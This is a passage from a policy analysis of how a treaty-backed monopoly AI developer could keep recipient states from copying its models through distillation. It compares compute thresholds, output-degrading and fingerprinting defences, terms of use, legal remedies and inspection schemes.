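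The two monopoly plans have opposite weaknesses. MAGIC's low threshold for outside training would leave recipients with old base models, but MAGIC itself would start at about GPT-4's level and advance cautiously. Today's open-weight models are already better than that, so recipients might have stronger models than the ones MAGIC shared. Intelsat for AGI would develop much faster, and its models would surpass old base models, but its high threshold would let recipients train new ones.

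MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would not catch the first run in the table. The limit is about 3 per cent of the compute needed to train the base model with 32 billion weights, and the run uses about 0.02 per cent. DeepSeek got large gains from a similar number of examples. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators ignore fine-tuning below 15 per cent of the original compute, which would exempt practically all distillation. They calculate that extra training starts to improve general ability measurably at about 14 per cent, but they use a scaling law for ordinary training text, and a model can learn far more per token from a strong teacher's worked solutions.

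A treaty could not recall weights that are already public. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes in a common format, so it fits on a memory stick. States could have public websites remove the files, forbid new releases, and require large data centres to register the models they run. These measures would probably deter hospitals and companies, but would be much less effective against a ministry that had kept a copy and wanted to train it in secret. They would also hurt users who run open models on their own machines to keep patient records private. MIRI's draft leaves people free to use existing models.

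The monopoly developer should also be careful about releasing its own model weights. Forethought's draft lets the project publish a model's weights after a two-thirds vote, and each publication would give recipients a newer base model to build their next copy on.

### Lower thresholds

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's threshold over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. If the threshold started at 10^24 and fell by a factor of three each year, it would take six and a half years to reach the compute used by the first run in the table. By then, distillation would presumably need less compute too.

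To catch that run now, a treaty would need a threshold of about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in about six days. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a good home computer might take between two and a half weeks and two months. At that threshold, the treaty would cover hobbyists and graduate students but still miss the run by Muennighoff and colleagues, which used about 3 × 10^19 FLOP by the same calculation.

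MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident, but even that level affects fairly modest projects. The Commission estimates that eight widely used models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion weights each took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A university that wanted to train a small model for a minority language would probably need permission from both governments' inspectors.

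Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold tenfold, but only for distilled models and similar cases. For MAGIC that would mean a threshold of 10^23, which would catch the largest run in the table but miss the other two. The factor of ten is rough, because it is based partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind it were not designed to measure savings in compute.

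### Counting the teacher's compute

A treaty could instead add some of the teacher's compute to the student's total. The narrowest version adds only the computation that produced the training examples. Busbridge and colleagues write the total as

C ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S

F is the number of operations needed to process one token, about two per weight. N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and teacher, and D_S is the number of tokens in the student's training data. Suppose the teacher uses a trillion weights per token. Writing the 800,000 examples takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, ten times as much as training on them, but the total is below 10^22. For the student with 32 billion weights trained on 16 million examples, the total rises to about 1.8 × 10^23, which is above MIRI's post-training limit.

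The European Union uses a version of this rule to decide which models pose systemic risk. Developers must count the computation used to generate any synthetic training data that isn't public, including examples they discarded, but not the computation used to train a teacher model. A small company must therefore keep records of every batch of text it generates. A recipient of shared models would also need the monopoly developer to disclose how much computation each answer took, which would reveal something about the size of its models.

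Under the same guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights must count the compute that went into them. If a treaty applied this rule to a threshold of 10^24, every student model built on a large open base model would exceed it, even if it had been fine-tuned for only a few minutes. So would most of the modified versions of large open models that people already use, such as one a hospital might use to sort referral letters.

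The broadest approach, which Pistillo and Villalobos also propose, is to regulate a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. This would cover every student of a monopoly developer's models. They expect the burden to be small, because fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10^25 FLOP. But that figure counts the organisations that could supply a large teacher, and the rule would apply to anyone who trained on a teacher's answers, including a clinic that used 500 of them. The rule would also be hard to enforce by monitoring chips, because a fine-tuning run looks much the same whoever wrote the examples.

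The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, was a compromise. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The $5 million threshold protects small developers but leaves out almost all the copying discussed here. MIRI estimates that a 10^24-operation run costs around a million dollars, so the first run in the table would cost less than $1,000 and the largest about $140,000.

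The bill also defined distillation narrowly, as "supervised" training of a smaller model with abilities similar or equivalent to the teacher's. A recipient could argue that this excluded reinforcement learning graded by the teacher, a student as large as its teacher, or a useful copy that was clearly worse. In *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz asked how often a distilled model would both cost $5 million and match the original closely enough.

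New York dropped the clause before the law took effect. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment signed in March 2026 leaves a single threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Testing what a model can do

Testing what a model can do would avoid these accounting problems, because the test would apply however the recipient had made the model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a test after training comes too late if the model turns out to be catastrophically dangerous.

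This objection is weaker for a distilled copy. The monopoly developer already has a model of roughly the copy's ability and presumably considered it safe enough to share. Finding a copy a month late would damage exclusivity but would be less of a shock than finding the first superintelligence a month late. A copy without the original's safeguards could still do harm in that month.

The harder problem is finding the copy to test. MIRI's draft provides for tests of new models, but developers need not report training runs below 10^22 FLOP. An owner could also hide its best model or submit a deliberately weakened one. Inspectors could look for copies in use by testing any model that runs in a large data centre or serves more than a certain number of people. This would exempt hobbyists and most academic research, but a small company with a popular product would have to pay for the tests and wait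 for the results.

Legislators would also have to define "comparable ability". An early draft of California's SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, would have covered models expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as those trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version of the bill, which the governor vetoed, left this out. Such a definition would protect a monopoly poorly unless the benchmarks used private tasks and changed regularly.

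### Approved training methods

MIRI's draft also limits any training run above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved techniques, to keep out new algorithms that would get more ability from the same compute. Fine-tuning on another model's answers is an old technique, so it would probably be on the list unless it was deliberately excluded. The draft leaves room to exclude it, because its definition of training methods includes how a developer generates and selects its data.

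The inspectors' access to that data is more useful against distillation than the list. A reviewer who found millions of answers from the monopoly developer's model could refuse permission before training began. The recipient might paraphrase the answers or lie about their origin, but it would have to do so convincingly across the whole dataset.

The list would delay legitimate developers and give them less freedom to experiment, since a researcher with a better method would need approval to try it at scale. A hospital might have to let foreign inspectors see patient records, although the draft requires supervised access and protection against copying. The draft also allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. With generous exceptions, inspecting the training data of runs above 10^22 looks like the best of these remedies for a monopoly plan. Below that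 level, the monopoly would have to rely on recipients' promises not to train on its outputs, and on whatever it could do to the outputs.

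## Changing or marking outputs so that they teach less

A developer can alter its model's answers before sending them out so that a student model learns less from them. It can also add a fingerprint, a statistical mark that the student picks up in training and that the developer can look for later. Researchers have tested both methods mostly on small open models and mathematics problems, because they can then train many students with little compute and check every answer.

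### Choosing words that mislead a student

Most work on the first aim starts from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025). A language model writes by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. Often several tokens are acceptable, and antidistillation sampling makes the model more likely to pick those that would harm a student model trained on the output.

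The developer doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. It works out which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors in, say, mathematics, and saves a second copy with that change. Training on a token that the worsened copy prefers would push a student in roughly the same bad direction, so the teacher gives such tokens a bonus:

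score(t) = log p(t)/T + λ · [log q⁻(t) − log q(t)]/ε

Here p(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, q(t) is the proxy's and q⁻(t) is the worsened copy's. T is the temperature, ε is the size of the change to the weights, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The teacher then draws each token with a probability proportional to exp(score). Suppose it gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.4 at temperature 1, and the bonus is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus". The new probabilities are 0.48 for "so" and 0.52 for "thus".

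The teacher was a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy and the student each had about 3 billion weights but came from different families, so the harm carried over to a kind of model the developer had not prepared for. The teacher's traces left the student worse than before distillation while the teacher was still 70 per cent accurate. When Savani and colleagues raised the temperature instead, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20 per cent before its traces had the same effect.

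Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, repeated the test with the same teacher and student on GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems. The student's score fell from 66.3 to 28.4 per cent, but the teacher's also fell, from 90.7 to 71.7. An ordinary user would therefore get a wrong answer more than one time in four, instead of about one in eleven. The traces also contained stray tokens and grammatical errors. The teacher's relative loss of accuracy was about 21 per cent, and Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, think that even 10 per cent would probably be too much for a company to accept.

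Making a student worse than it was before training is also less useful than it looks, because a copier that tests the student will notice, discard it and go back to the base model.

### Rewriting the explanation

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) have a second model rewrite each finished trace, leaving the teacher unchanged. To choose the rewriter's instruction, they had a language model propose candidates, trained small proxy models on the traces each candidate produced, and kept the one that lowered the proxies' performance most. That instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that would obscure the reasoning for non-specialists.

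Li and colleagues edit the trace more systematically:

1. The teacher solves the problem as usual.
2. A small model reduces the trace to a skeleton, a list of abstract steps that records which steps depend on which.
3. A program merges some of the steps, in blocks of at most four.
4. The teacher turns the skeleton back into dense, formal prose that leaves out the intermediate working, and the software attaches the original answer.

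The answer is fixed before the editing starts, so the teacher's accuracy cannot change. The table compares the three methods on GSM8K, using the same teacher and a Llama student with 3 billion weights. Scores are percentages before and after the defence, and the starting scores differ because the two groups ran their own tests.

| Method | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 90.7 → 71.7 | 66.3 → 28.4 |
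| Rewriting the trace | 88.8 → 91.6 | 57.7 → 8.6 |
| Editing after the answer | 90.7 → 90.7 | 66.3 → 19.0 |

Rewriting improved the teacher's accuracy because the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was a much stronger model and corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A monopoly developer would have no stronger model to correct its best one. When Ma and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and rewriter, the teacher's accuracy stayed at about 93 per cent, and the student's still fell from 54.5 to 19.9 per cent.

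On these figures, rewriting and editing seem to have almost no drawback except the extra computation, which for editing roughly doubles the processing time. But accuracy measures only the final answer. When Ma and colleagues had a language model grade the quality of the traces, the rewritten ones scored 3.83 out of 5, against 4.01 for the originals and 2.71 for antidistillation sampling. The model that graded Li and colleagues' edited traces marked them down by at most 6.2 per cent. A language model is a poor judge of how easily people can follow a trace, because it has no trouble with technical vocabulary. A nurse checking a dose would get the right number, but with an explanation made deliberately hard to follow.

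Two further experiments suggest that the explanation loses content as well as clarity. When Ma and colleagues told the teacher to write in the obscure style from the start, the students did nearly as well as on normal traces, so the vocabulary can't be what stops students learning from rewritten traces. In Li and colleagues' tests, the bare skeleton alone lowered the student's score from 66.3 to 44.3, almost half of the total effect. Ma and colleagues also trained the Llama student on final answers without reasoning, and it scored 5.2, not far below the 8.6 it reached with rewritten traces. If a rewritten trace teaches a student little more than no trace, a human reader may not learn much from it either.

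The leading companies already hide raw traces, so a developer that did the same would have to apply these methods to the explanations in its answers. Recipients rely on those explanations more when they can't see the trace.

### Blurring the token probabilities

Fang and colleagues protect the token probabilities for a developer that wants to share them. They start from conditional mutual information, I(X; Z | Y), where X is the text so far, Y is the correct next token and Z is the teacher's set of scores for all possible tokens. It measures how much the scores reveal about the text once the correct token is known. If it were zero, the probabilities would teach a student model no more than plain text would.

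Nobody can calculate this directly for a large language model, so Fang and colleagues use a substitute. They multiply the scores by a matrix and train the matrix to make the following loss small:

L = −log p(correct token) + λ · cos(g, g′)

The first term keeps the correct token probable. In the second term, g is the correction a proxy student's weights would receive from the original scores, and g′ is the correction from the altered scores. The cosine is 1 when the two corrections point the same way and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. After training it was about −0.2, so the altered scores pushed the proxy slightly backwards.

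On a set of competition mathematics problems, a Qwen teacher with 7 billion weights fell from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent, and a student with 3 billion fell from 50.8 to 44.0. The student lost only 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on a test of general knowledge.

The teacher's unaltered probabilities also gave the student little that needed protecting. They added only 1.4 points to the 49.4 it scored on the competition problems when it trained on the benchmark's own solutions without any teacher. A copier that found the altered probabilities harmful could therefore ignore them and lose almost nothing. An honest user who wanted the probabilities as a measure of confidence would probably lose more, because the method removes information about how plausible the alternatives were. Accuracy scores would not measure that loss.

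### Tests that found little protection

Jiang compared nine defences under identical conditions, including removing the working from answers. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Each defence altered the same 10,000 stored answers. The table gives the strongest version of each type of defence. The last column, calculated from Jiang's relative losses, gives the mathematics score that an ordinary user would get from the teacher.

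| Change to the answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30 per cent deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Wrong answers lowered the honest user's results by 18 points and the copier's by about one. This may be because the student learns from thousands of examples whose errors don't all teach it the same thing, while a patient or an engineer relies on a single answer. Removing the working was the only defence that hurt the student's results much, and it hurt the teacher's own results far more. None of the nine defences substantially reduced the student's programming ability.

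Jiang concludes that changing outputs is generally not enough to prevent distillation. But the study tested only one pair of models from the same family, which may make copying easier, and it left out antidistillation sampling and fingerprints. On the other hand, its copier asked each question once and trained on whatever answer it got, and a more careful copier would do better.

Jiang's paraphrasing failed but Ma and colleagues' rewriting worked very well, probably mostly because the instructions differed. Jiang's paraphraser could reorganise an answer freely but had to keep it correct and preserve its meaning, while Ma and colleagues' rewriter had to obscure the reasoning. A student model seems able to learn from any explanation that keeps everything a reader needs.

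How well a defence works depends on the copier's resources as well as on the defence itself. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that a test result means little unless it comes with the copier's query budget (how many requests it can make) and data budget (how many different questions it has). They also want researchers to specify what the API lets a user do. Most published tests set both budgets to the size of a benchmark, simply for convenience. When Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 questions and varied the query budget, the student's loss ranged from about 40 per cent to only a few per cent. They warn that a defence with an unstated budget can create a false sense of security and leave its owner worse off than having no defence.

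A recipient state's ordinary use would give it a very large budget of both kinds. It could also keep training the student after distillation, and Javaheri and colleagues found that further training can remove the protection measured right after distillation. The large effects in the published tests are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would hold against a state.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a newer method, meant to spare honest users, that changes the teacher's style only when the developer has flagged a query as malicious. This is sensible if the flags are accurate, but copying is hard to tell from ordinary use, and a medical school flagged by mistake would get stranger explanations without knowing why.

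### Fingerprints that a student inherits

A fingerprint is meant to make a student's origin detectable without reducing its abilities. In the most common scheme, the developer keeps a secret key. Before the model writes each token, software combines the key with the last few tokens to mark a random half of the vocabulary as green and the other half as red. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely to be chosen. Readers wouldn't notice, because the green half changes at every step, but anyone with the key can detect the bias by counting green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text learns a weaker version of the same bias.

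To test a suspect, inspectors show it many unfinished passages and record what it writes next. A model that never trained on marked text should choose a green token half the time. If it chooses green more often, the inspectors calculate

p ≤ exp(−2n(g − ½)²)

where n is the number of passages, g is the share of green tokens, and p is the probability of such a high share arising by chance. With 10,000 passages and a share of 52 per cent, p is at most exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. With a share of 51 per cent the limit is about 1 in 7, which is no basis for an accusation.

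The simple scheme gives every green token the same bonus, including tokens that make no sense in context. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a proxy model to estimate which tokens would most strengthen a student's preference for green. The bonus for a token is q(1 − G) if it is green and −qG if it is red, where q is the proxy's probability for that token and G is its total probability for all green tokens. If G is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0005. The mark therefore mainly affects choices between words that were already likely.

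Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on marked GSM8K traces and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest case, the inspectors could not see the student's weights, the student came from a different model family than the proxy, and the test passages were answers it had not trained on. In that case, the method caught 55 per cent of the marked students with no false alarms, compared with 24 per cent for the simple scheme.

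Even this improved mark greatly reduced the teacher's accuracy. The teacher scored 67 per cent in that test, while Ma and colleagues measured the same model at 88.8 per cent without a mark, though under somewhat different settings. A lighter mark reduces accuracy less but is harder to detect. A mark is also harder to detect when it appears in only part of the student's training data. In *TextSeal* (2026), however, students trained on marked reasoning for 5,000 problems did about as well as students trained on unmarked reasoning, so a mark need not reduce the quality of the text.

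### A planted phrase

In Ma and colleagues' fingerprint, the rewriter hides an arbitrary statement, such as "x137 = 666", in 10 per cent of the traces. Inspectors later give the suspect model the first half of the statement and check whether it supplies the second. The table shows how often inspectors detected marked students and how often they wrongly accused unmarked ones, with 100 trials for each entry.

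| Student | Detected, 5 queries | Detected, 20 queries | False alarms, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The teacher's accuracy was 91.0 per cent, slightly above its unmarked score, again with help from the stronger rewriter. In these tests, this fingerprint was more reliable than the statistical one and better at preserving the teacher's accuracy. Its drawback is that one trace in ten contains a statement unrelated to the problem. Such statements are harmless in a mathematics exercise but unwelcome in a patient's notes, so a developer would have to keep them out of medical and legal answers. The developer would also have to put them in text the recipient can see, since a copier can't train on a hidden trace.

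Inspectors need different access to check for the two kinds of fingerprint. To find the planted phrase, they need only ask the suspect model ordinary questions, as any customer could. The statistical test works best with the weights, which let inspectors compute the probabilities directly. Without the weights, inspectors need more queries and must be able to supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. Libon and colleagues note that recent Claude models no longer allow this, but a treaty could require recipients to permit it for inspections. Inspectors can't run either test on a model that a ministry keeps secret and runs on its own machines.

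### From a positive test to evidence

A company might close an account on strong suspicion, but a state accused of breaking a treaty will want to see how often the test is wrong. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and got a slightly higher one when it tested students of an unmarked teacher. It recommends including such students as controls in any audit. The developer can train them itself, and a neutral laboratory could repeat the work.

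A developer could give each state its own key, so that a positive test also showed whose outputs the student had learned from. But checking more keys produces more false matches. If inspectors checked one suspect model against 190 keys and accepted a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each, they would expect about two false matches. To keep the overall risk at 1 per cent, they would need p below about 1 in 19,000 before counting a match with any key. With 10,000 passages, this requires a green share of at least 52.2 per cent.

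A true match shows that a student model trained on marked outputs, but inspectors would need access logs or training records to show that somebody collected them on purpose. A base model trained on the web may absorb marked text that its owner never requested, as DeepSeek's base model absorbed answers from OpenAI's models.

A negative result is weaker evidence, because marks do not always survive copying, as *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out. The student may also have trained on a subject the developer didn't mark. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a mark placed in mathematics answers appeared in 57 of 100 test responses, well above the threshold of 22, when only 50 of a student's 1,000 training examples came from mathematics. It appeared in none when the student had seen no mathematics examples, so a developer would need marks in every subject worth copying.

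The developer also has to show that it did not choose the key after seeing the suspect's answers, since it could then have searched for one that happened to match. It could show this by depositing its keys with a neutral body before it shares a model, and letting that body run the test.

### What a monopoly developer could use

A company that degrades its answers risks losing customers to a competitor. A monopoly developer would have no competitors, but it would break its side of the bargain if it secretly gave recipients worse answers, and a state that discovered this would have a good excuse to build its own model. Deliberate errors would be the worst way to degrade answers, since Jiang's results suggest that they would harm patients and engineers much more than copiers.

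Limits are easier to justify when recipients know about them. A developer might offer shorter explanations of its methods in a few sensitive subjects and say so in the agreement, which would let a recipient arrange other checks. The developer should still test the limit against a copier with a state's budget before relying on it.

Fingerprints fit the bargain better if they are light enough not to reduce accuracy. The developer can announce that its outputs carry them, publish their measured effect on accuracy, and keep only the keys secret. Honest recipients would lose little and gain some protection, because a test with a known error rate is better than an accusation based on the volume of their requests. But fingerprints don't make a student model trained on the outputs any less capable. They deter copying only if recipients expect inspectors to find them and the treaty's members to act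 on the result.

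## Terms of use that could bind recipient states, and how to enforce them

AI companies already make customers promise not to copy their models. A monopoly developer could borrow some of the wording, but the companies wrote it to guard against commercial rivals and to bind customers they can take to court.

### What the terms forbid in 2026

OpenAI's agreement with business customers bars them from using outputs to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with" its products. But customers may train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they don't distribute or sell them, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. This wording dates from May 2025, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, still list the agreement among its governing contracts. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also forbid extracting outputs automatically.

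Anthropic's *Usage Policy* looks stricter. The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 (the date given in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*) forbids customers to "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, whether or not the model competes with Claude. Anthropic's support page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is more lenient. It permits classifiers and tools for summarising, searching or extracting information, and rules out general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended writing. But it also forbids using outputs as "training targets", which, read literally, would rule out a classifier that learns from Claude's labels. A cautious customer would have to ask for written permission.

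Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to "develop models that compete with the Services" or to extract or replicate any part of them. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, also lists the ban on competing models in the 2026 version (*Gemini API Terms of Service*). Google's general terms go further and bar the use of AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models, though ConductAtlas notes that they don't specify exactly which content this covers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers and found that strictness varied substantially.

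Public bodies accept much the same rules. OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers and Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which apply to schools, both contain the ban on competing models. Anthropic may also agree to different restrictions with some governments.

A sharing agreement needs a test based on how broad and capable the student model is, rather than on whether it "competes" with the developer. A health ministry that distils a general model for its own staff sells nothing, so it doesn't compete with anyone, but it may have ended the developer's exclusivity. A small firm that sells a grammar checker trained on the developer's answers does compete in a minor way, but it doesn't threaten that exclusivity.

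### How far the law reaches

Contract law is the obvious basis for these bans, but a contract binds only those who accepted it. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained on conversations that other people had posted. OpenAI's agreement also limits most claims to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. That could be a small sum, since MiniMax's exchanges with Claude probably cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. The limit doesn't cover wilful misconduct, which deliberate distillation presumably is, but OpenAI would still have to prove its loss, and suspending the account is quicker than suing.

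Copyright gives the companies almost no protection against distillation. Sokhansanj explains that distillation doesn't copy a model's code, and that American copyright law protects AI-generated text only where a person contributed enough to it. OpenAI also assigns its customers whatever rights it has in the outputs. Patents offer little more protection, because a distiller doesn't have to use a patented method.

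Ordinary answers are hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can obtain them. The most helpful precedent for the companies is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court allowed a claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes to proceed. The defendant had allegedly collected enough of a private database to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling extends to distillation, since the case also involved copied software. Toner leaves the possibility open, because a company that uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might be acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The companies would have a stronger claim over hidden reasoning traces, but Sokhansanj sees no evidence that distillers have obtained them in full.

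The main American law on computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money did not violate the act, because he was allowed to use the database and his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, by contrast, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials to get records from a state website. An AI company therefore has a much better case against a banned customer who returns under a false name than against a customer who trains a model on answers they were entitled to request.

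Export controls also have a gap. The US Commerce Department doesn't treat API access as a controlled item, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If the department put a distiller on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties, American suppliers would have to screen that company but might still be free to answer its API requests.

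In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House blamed foreign entities, mostly in China, for industrial-scale distillation campaigns. It promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the culprits accountable, but a memorandum cannot create a new offence. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions and have the State Department publish a list of distillers. In June, CNAS was still urging Congress to enact both that bill and the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate access to controlled technology through cloud services and APIs. In July, Sokhansanj described the sanctions as a proposal.

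Most of these tools work against people who get access by fraud. A state in a sharing scheme would have access in its own name, so the developer would have to restrict what the state does with the model's answers. American law is weakest at enforcing that kind of restriction.

### When the customer is a state

Many countries' courts will hear claims against a foreign state over its commercial dealings but not over its acts of government. Buying API access looks commercial, but training a model for the army doesn't. Even if the developer won its claim, it could rarely seize state property that is in public use. International organisations usually have immunity too, so a ministry that lost its access through a false accusation couldn't sue the developer. The International Court of Justice decides cases only between states, so it couldn't hear a dispute between a state and the developer. The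 access agreement would therefore have to set up an arbitration panel, and both sides would have to agree in advance to accept its rulings.

A recipient state would not automatically be responsible for what companies in its territory do. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for its own organs and for private parties that act on its instructions or under its control. Knowing what a company is doing is not enough, so even if the Chinese government was aware of the distillation campaigns, as American agencies believe it probably was, that alone would not make China responsible for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by requiring each member to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. A sharing treaty could include the same duty and add deadlines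 for investigating complaints.

Damages would matter less than they do between companies, because nobody could put a credible price on lost exclusivity and money wouldn't restore it. A more useful remedy would be to make the offending state withdraw the student model and delete the data, and to cut some of its access. The treaty would need its own procedure for this. Under the default rules on treaty breaches, the other members must generally agree unanimously before they suspend a treaty towards the offender, which is too slow.

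The agreement would also have to keep the ban on training rival models in force while a state's access is suspended. Otherwise the state could argue that the suspension had released it from the ban, and start building its own model.

### Which training to forbid

The forbidden uses have to include more than fine-tuning on answers. An agreement could bar recipients from using outputs to train a general-purpose model, to grade its attempts or to write its exercises. CNAS adds data cleaning, in which a strong model removes errors and duplicates from somebody else's training data. This can improve a student without leaving a single sentence by the teacher in the data. (CNAS also builds foreign adversaries into its definition of adversarial distillation, which suits American security policy but not a treaty whose members are supposed to have equal duties.)

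Hospitals and ministries would remain free to store answers, search them, publish them and use the models to write software. A recipient could therefore have the developer's model write the code for training a student model. Banning this would put ordinary programming under suspicion, so the terms probably shouldn't try. A clear definition would rule out the defence that Chinese officials used in Chengdu, but it wouldn't stop a state willing to lie. It would also require an honest state to give up one of the cheapest ways to become less dependent on the developer.

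Licences for narrow models could return some of that independence. A hospital might want a small model that sorts referral letters on its own computers, so that no patient data leaves the building. OpenAI's exception for classifiers and Anthropic's list of permitted tools are reasonable starting points. The hospital would describe the task, the data and the base model, and the developer would test the finished student model on private tasks outside the licensed subject, such as law or programming. A large improvement over the base model on those tasks would suggest that the student had learned more than the licence allowed.

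Gudibande and colleagues' results suggest that such models would be useful, since their narrow imitation closed most of the gap to ChatGPT on one kind of question. However, a state with fifty licences could combine the fifty datasets and train a general model, so each licence should restrict the data as well as the student model. Recipients would face delays and would have to tell the developer what they planned to build. The developer could reduce these burdens by training common narrow models itself and handing over the weights.

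### Who may use the models, and how much

OpenAI forbids customers to share logins, resell access or trade API keys. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale and the use of new accounts to get around a ban. Both companies are fighting a large grey market. CNAS describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that resell access to American models in China. It found that the leading reseller of Claude had recorded more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists banned accounts as an ordinary operating expense.

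A treaty could require each state to verify the institutions that use the models and to shut down resellers. This would remove most false accounts, but it wouldn't stop a real university from lending its access to a company. Giving the developer or the recipient's own government a list of who asked what would be dangerous, and journalists or opposition politicians might stop using the service. The treaty could instead have institutions give their users coded identities, which a neutral body would decode only if the arbitration panel ordered it.

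Limits on volume are easy to enforce but do little to prevent distillation, because it can take far fewer exchanges than a country's ordinary use. If everyone in a country of ten million people asked one question a week, they would send 520 million questions a year. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies would be 3 per cent of that, and the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its student models would be about 0.15 per cent. A limit on tokens would not help either. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the fine-tuning data for R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. If the developer capped the whole country's annual use at that amount, each person would get 640 tokens a year, or roughly one answer.

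Limits on individual accounts are more useful, because a collector then needs many accounts, and a group of accounts that behave alike is easier to notice. Honest users would sometimes reach the limits too, for instance when a hospital wanted to review ten years of records in a week.

### Registration and inspection

A state could promise to register every model trained or further trained on its territory that runs in a large data centre or serves more than, say, 10,000 people. Inspectors who found an unregistered model would then have proof of a breach without having to show where its abilities came from. Registration is feasible on a national scale, since China already requires many public AI services to file with its regulator. But the register would miss a model that a ministry ran in secret for a few hundred officials. States would also be reluctant to tell an international body about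 military or intelligence models, and if the treaty exempted those, a state could hide a copied model among them.

Inspecting training data gives stronger evidence. The developer could store a hash of each answer, a short code that in practice nobody can turn back into the text. A neutral laboratory would hash the recipient's training data and look for matches, so neither side would have to show the other its files. Hashing whole answers would miss any that the recipient had paraphrased, so inspectors would need to hash short passages or read samples as well. They would find even less if the developer's model had only graded a student model's attempts, because the records would contain its scores instead of its text.

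Letting foreign inspectors read samples of training data considerably reduces privacy, because the data may include patient notes or tax files. A state that allows this has to trust the inspectors. It also loses some independence, because its researchers would know that the developer might learn about any new method they tried.

### What a single supplier can see

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four groups: what a user asks, who the user is, where the request comes from, and how the user behaves over time. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI made three recommendations to American companies:

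1. Look for unusual prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed and subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers so that they gain less from them.
3. Share intelligence, so that companies can recognise a campaign spread over several services.

A monopoly developer could adopt the first. The second would mean breaking its side of the bargain on suspicion alone.

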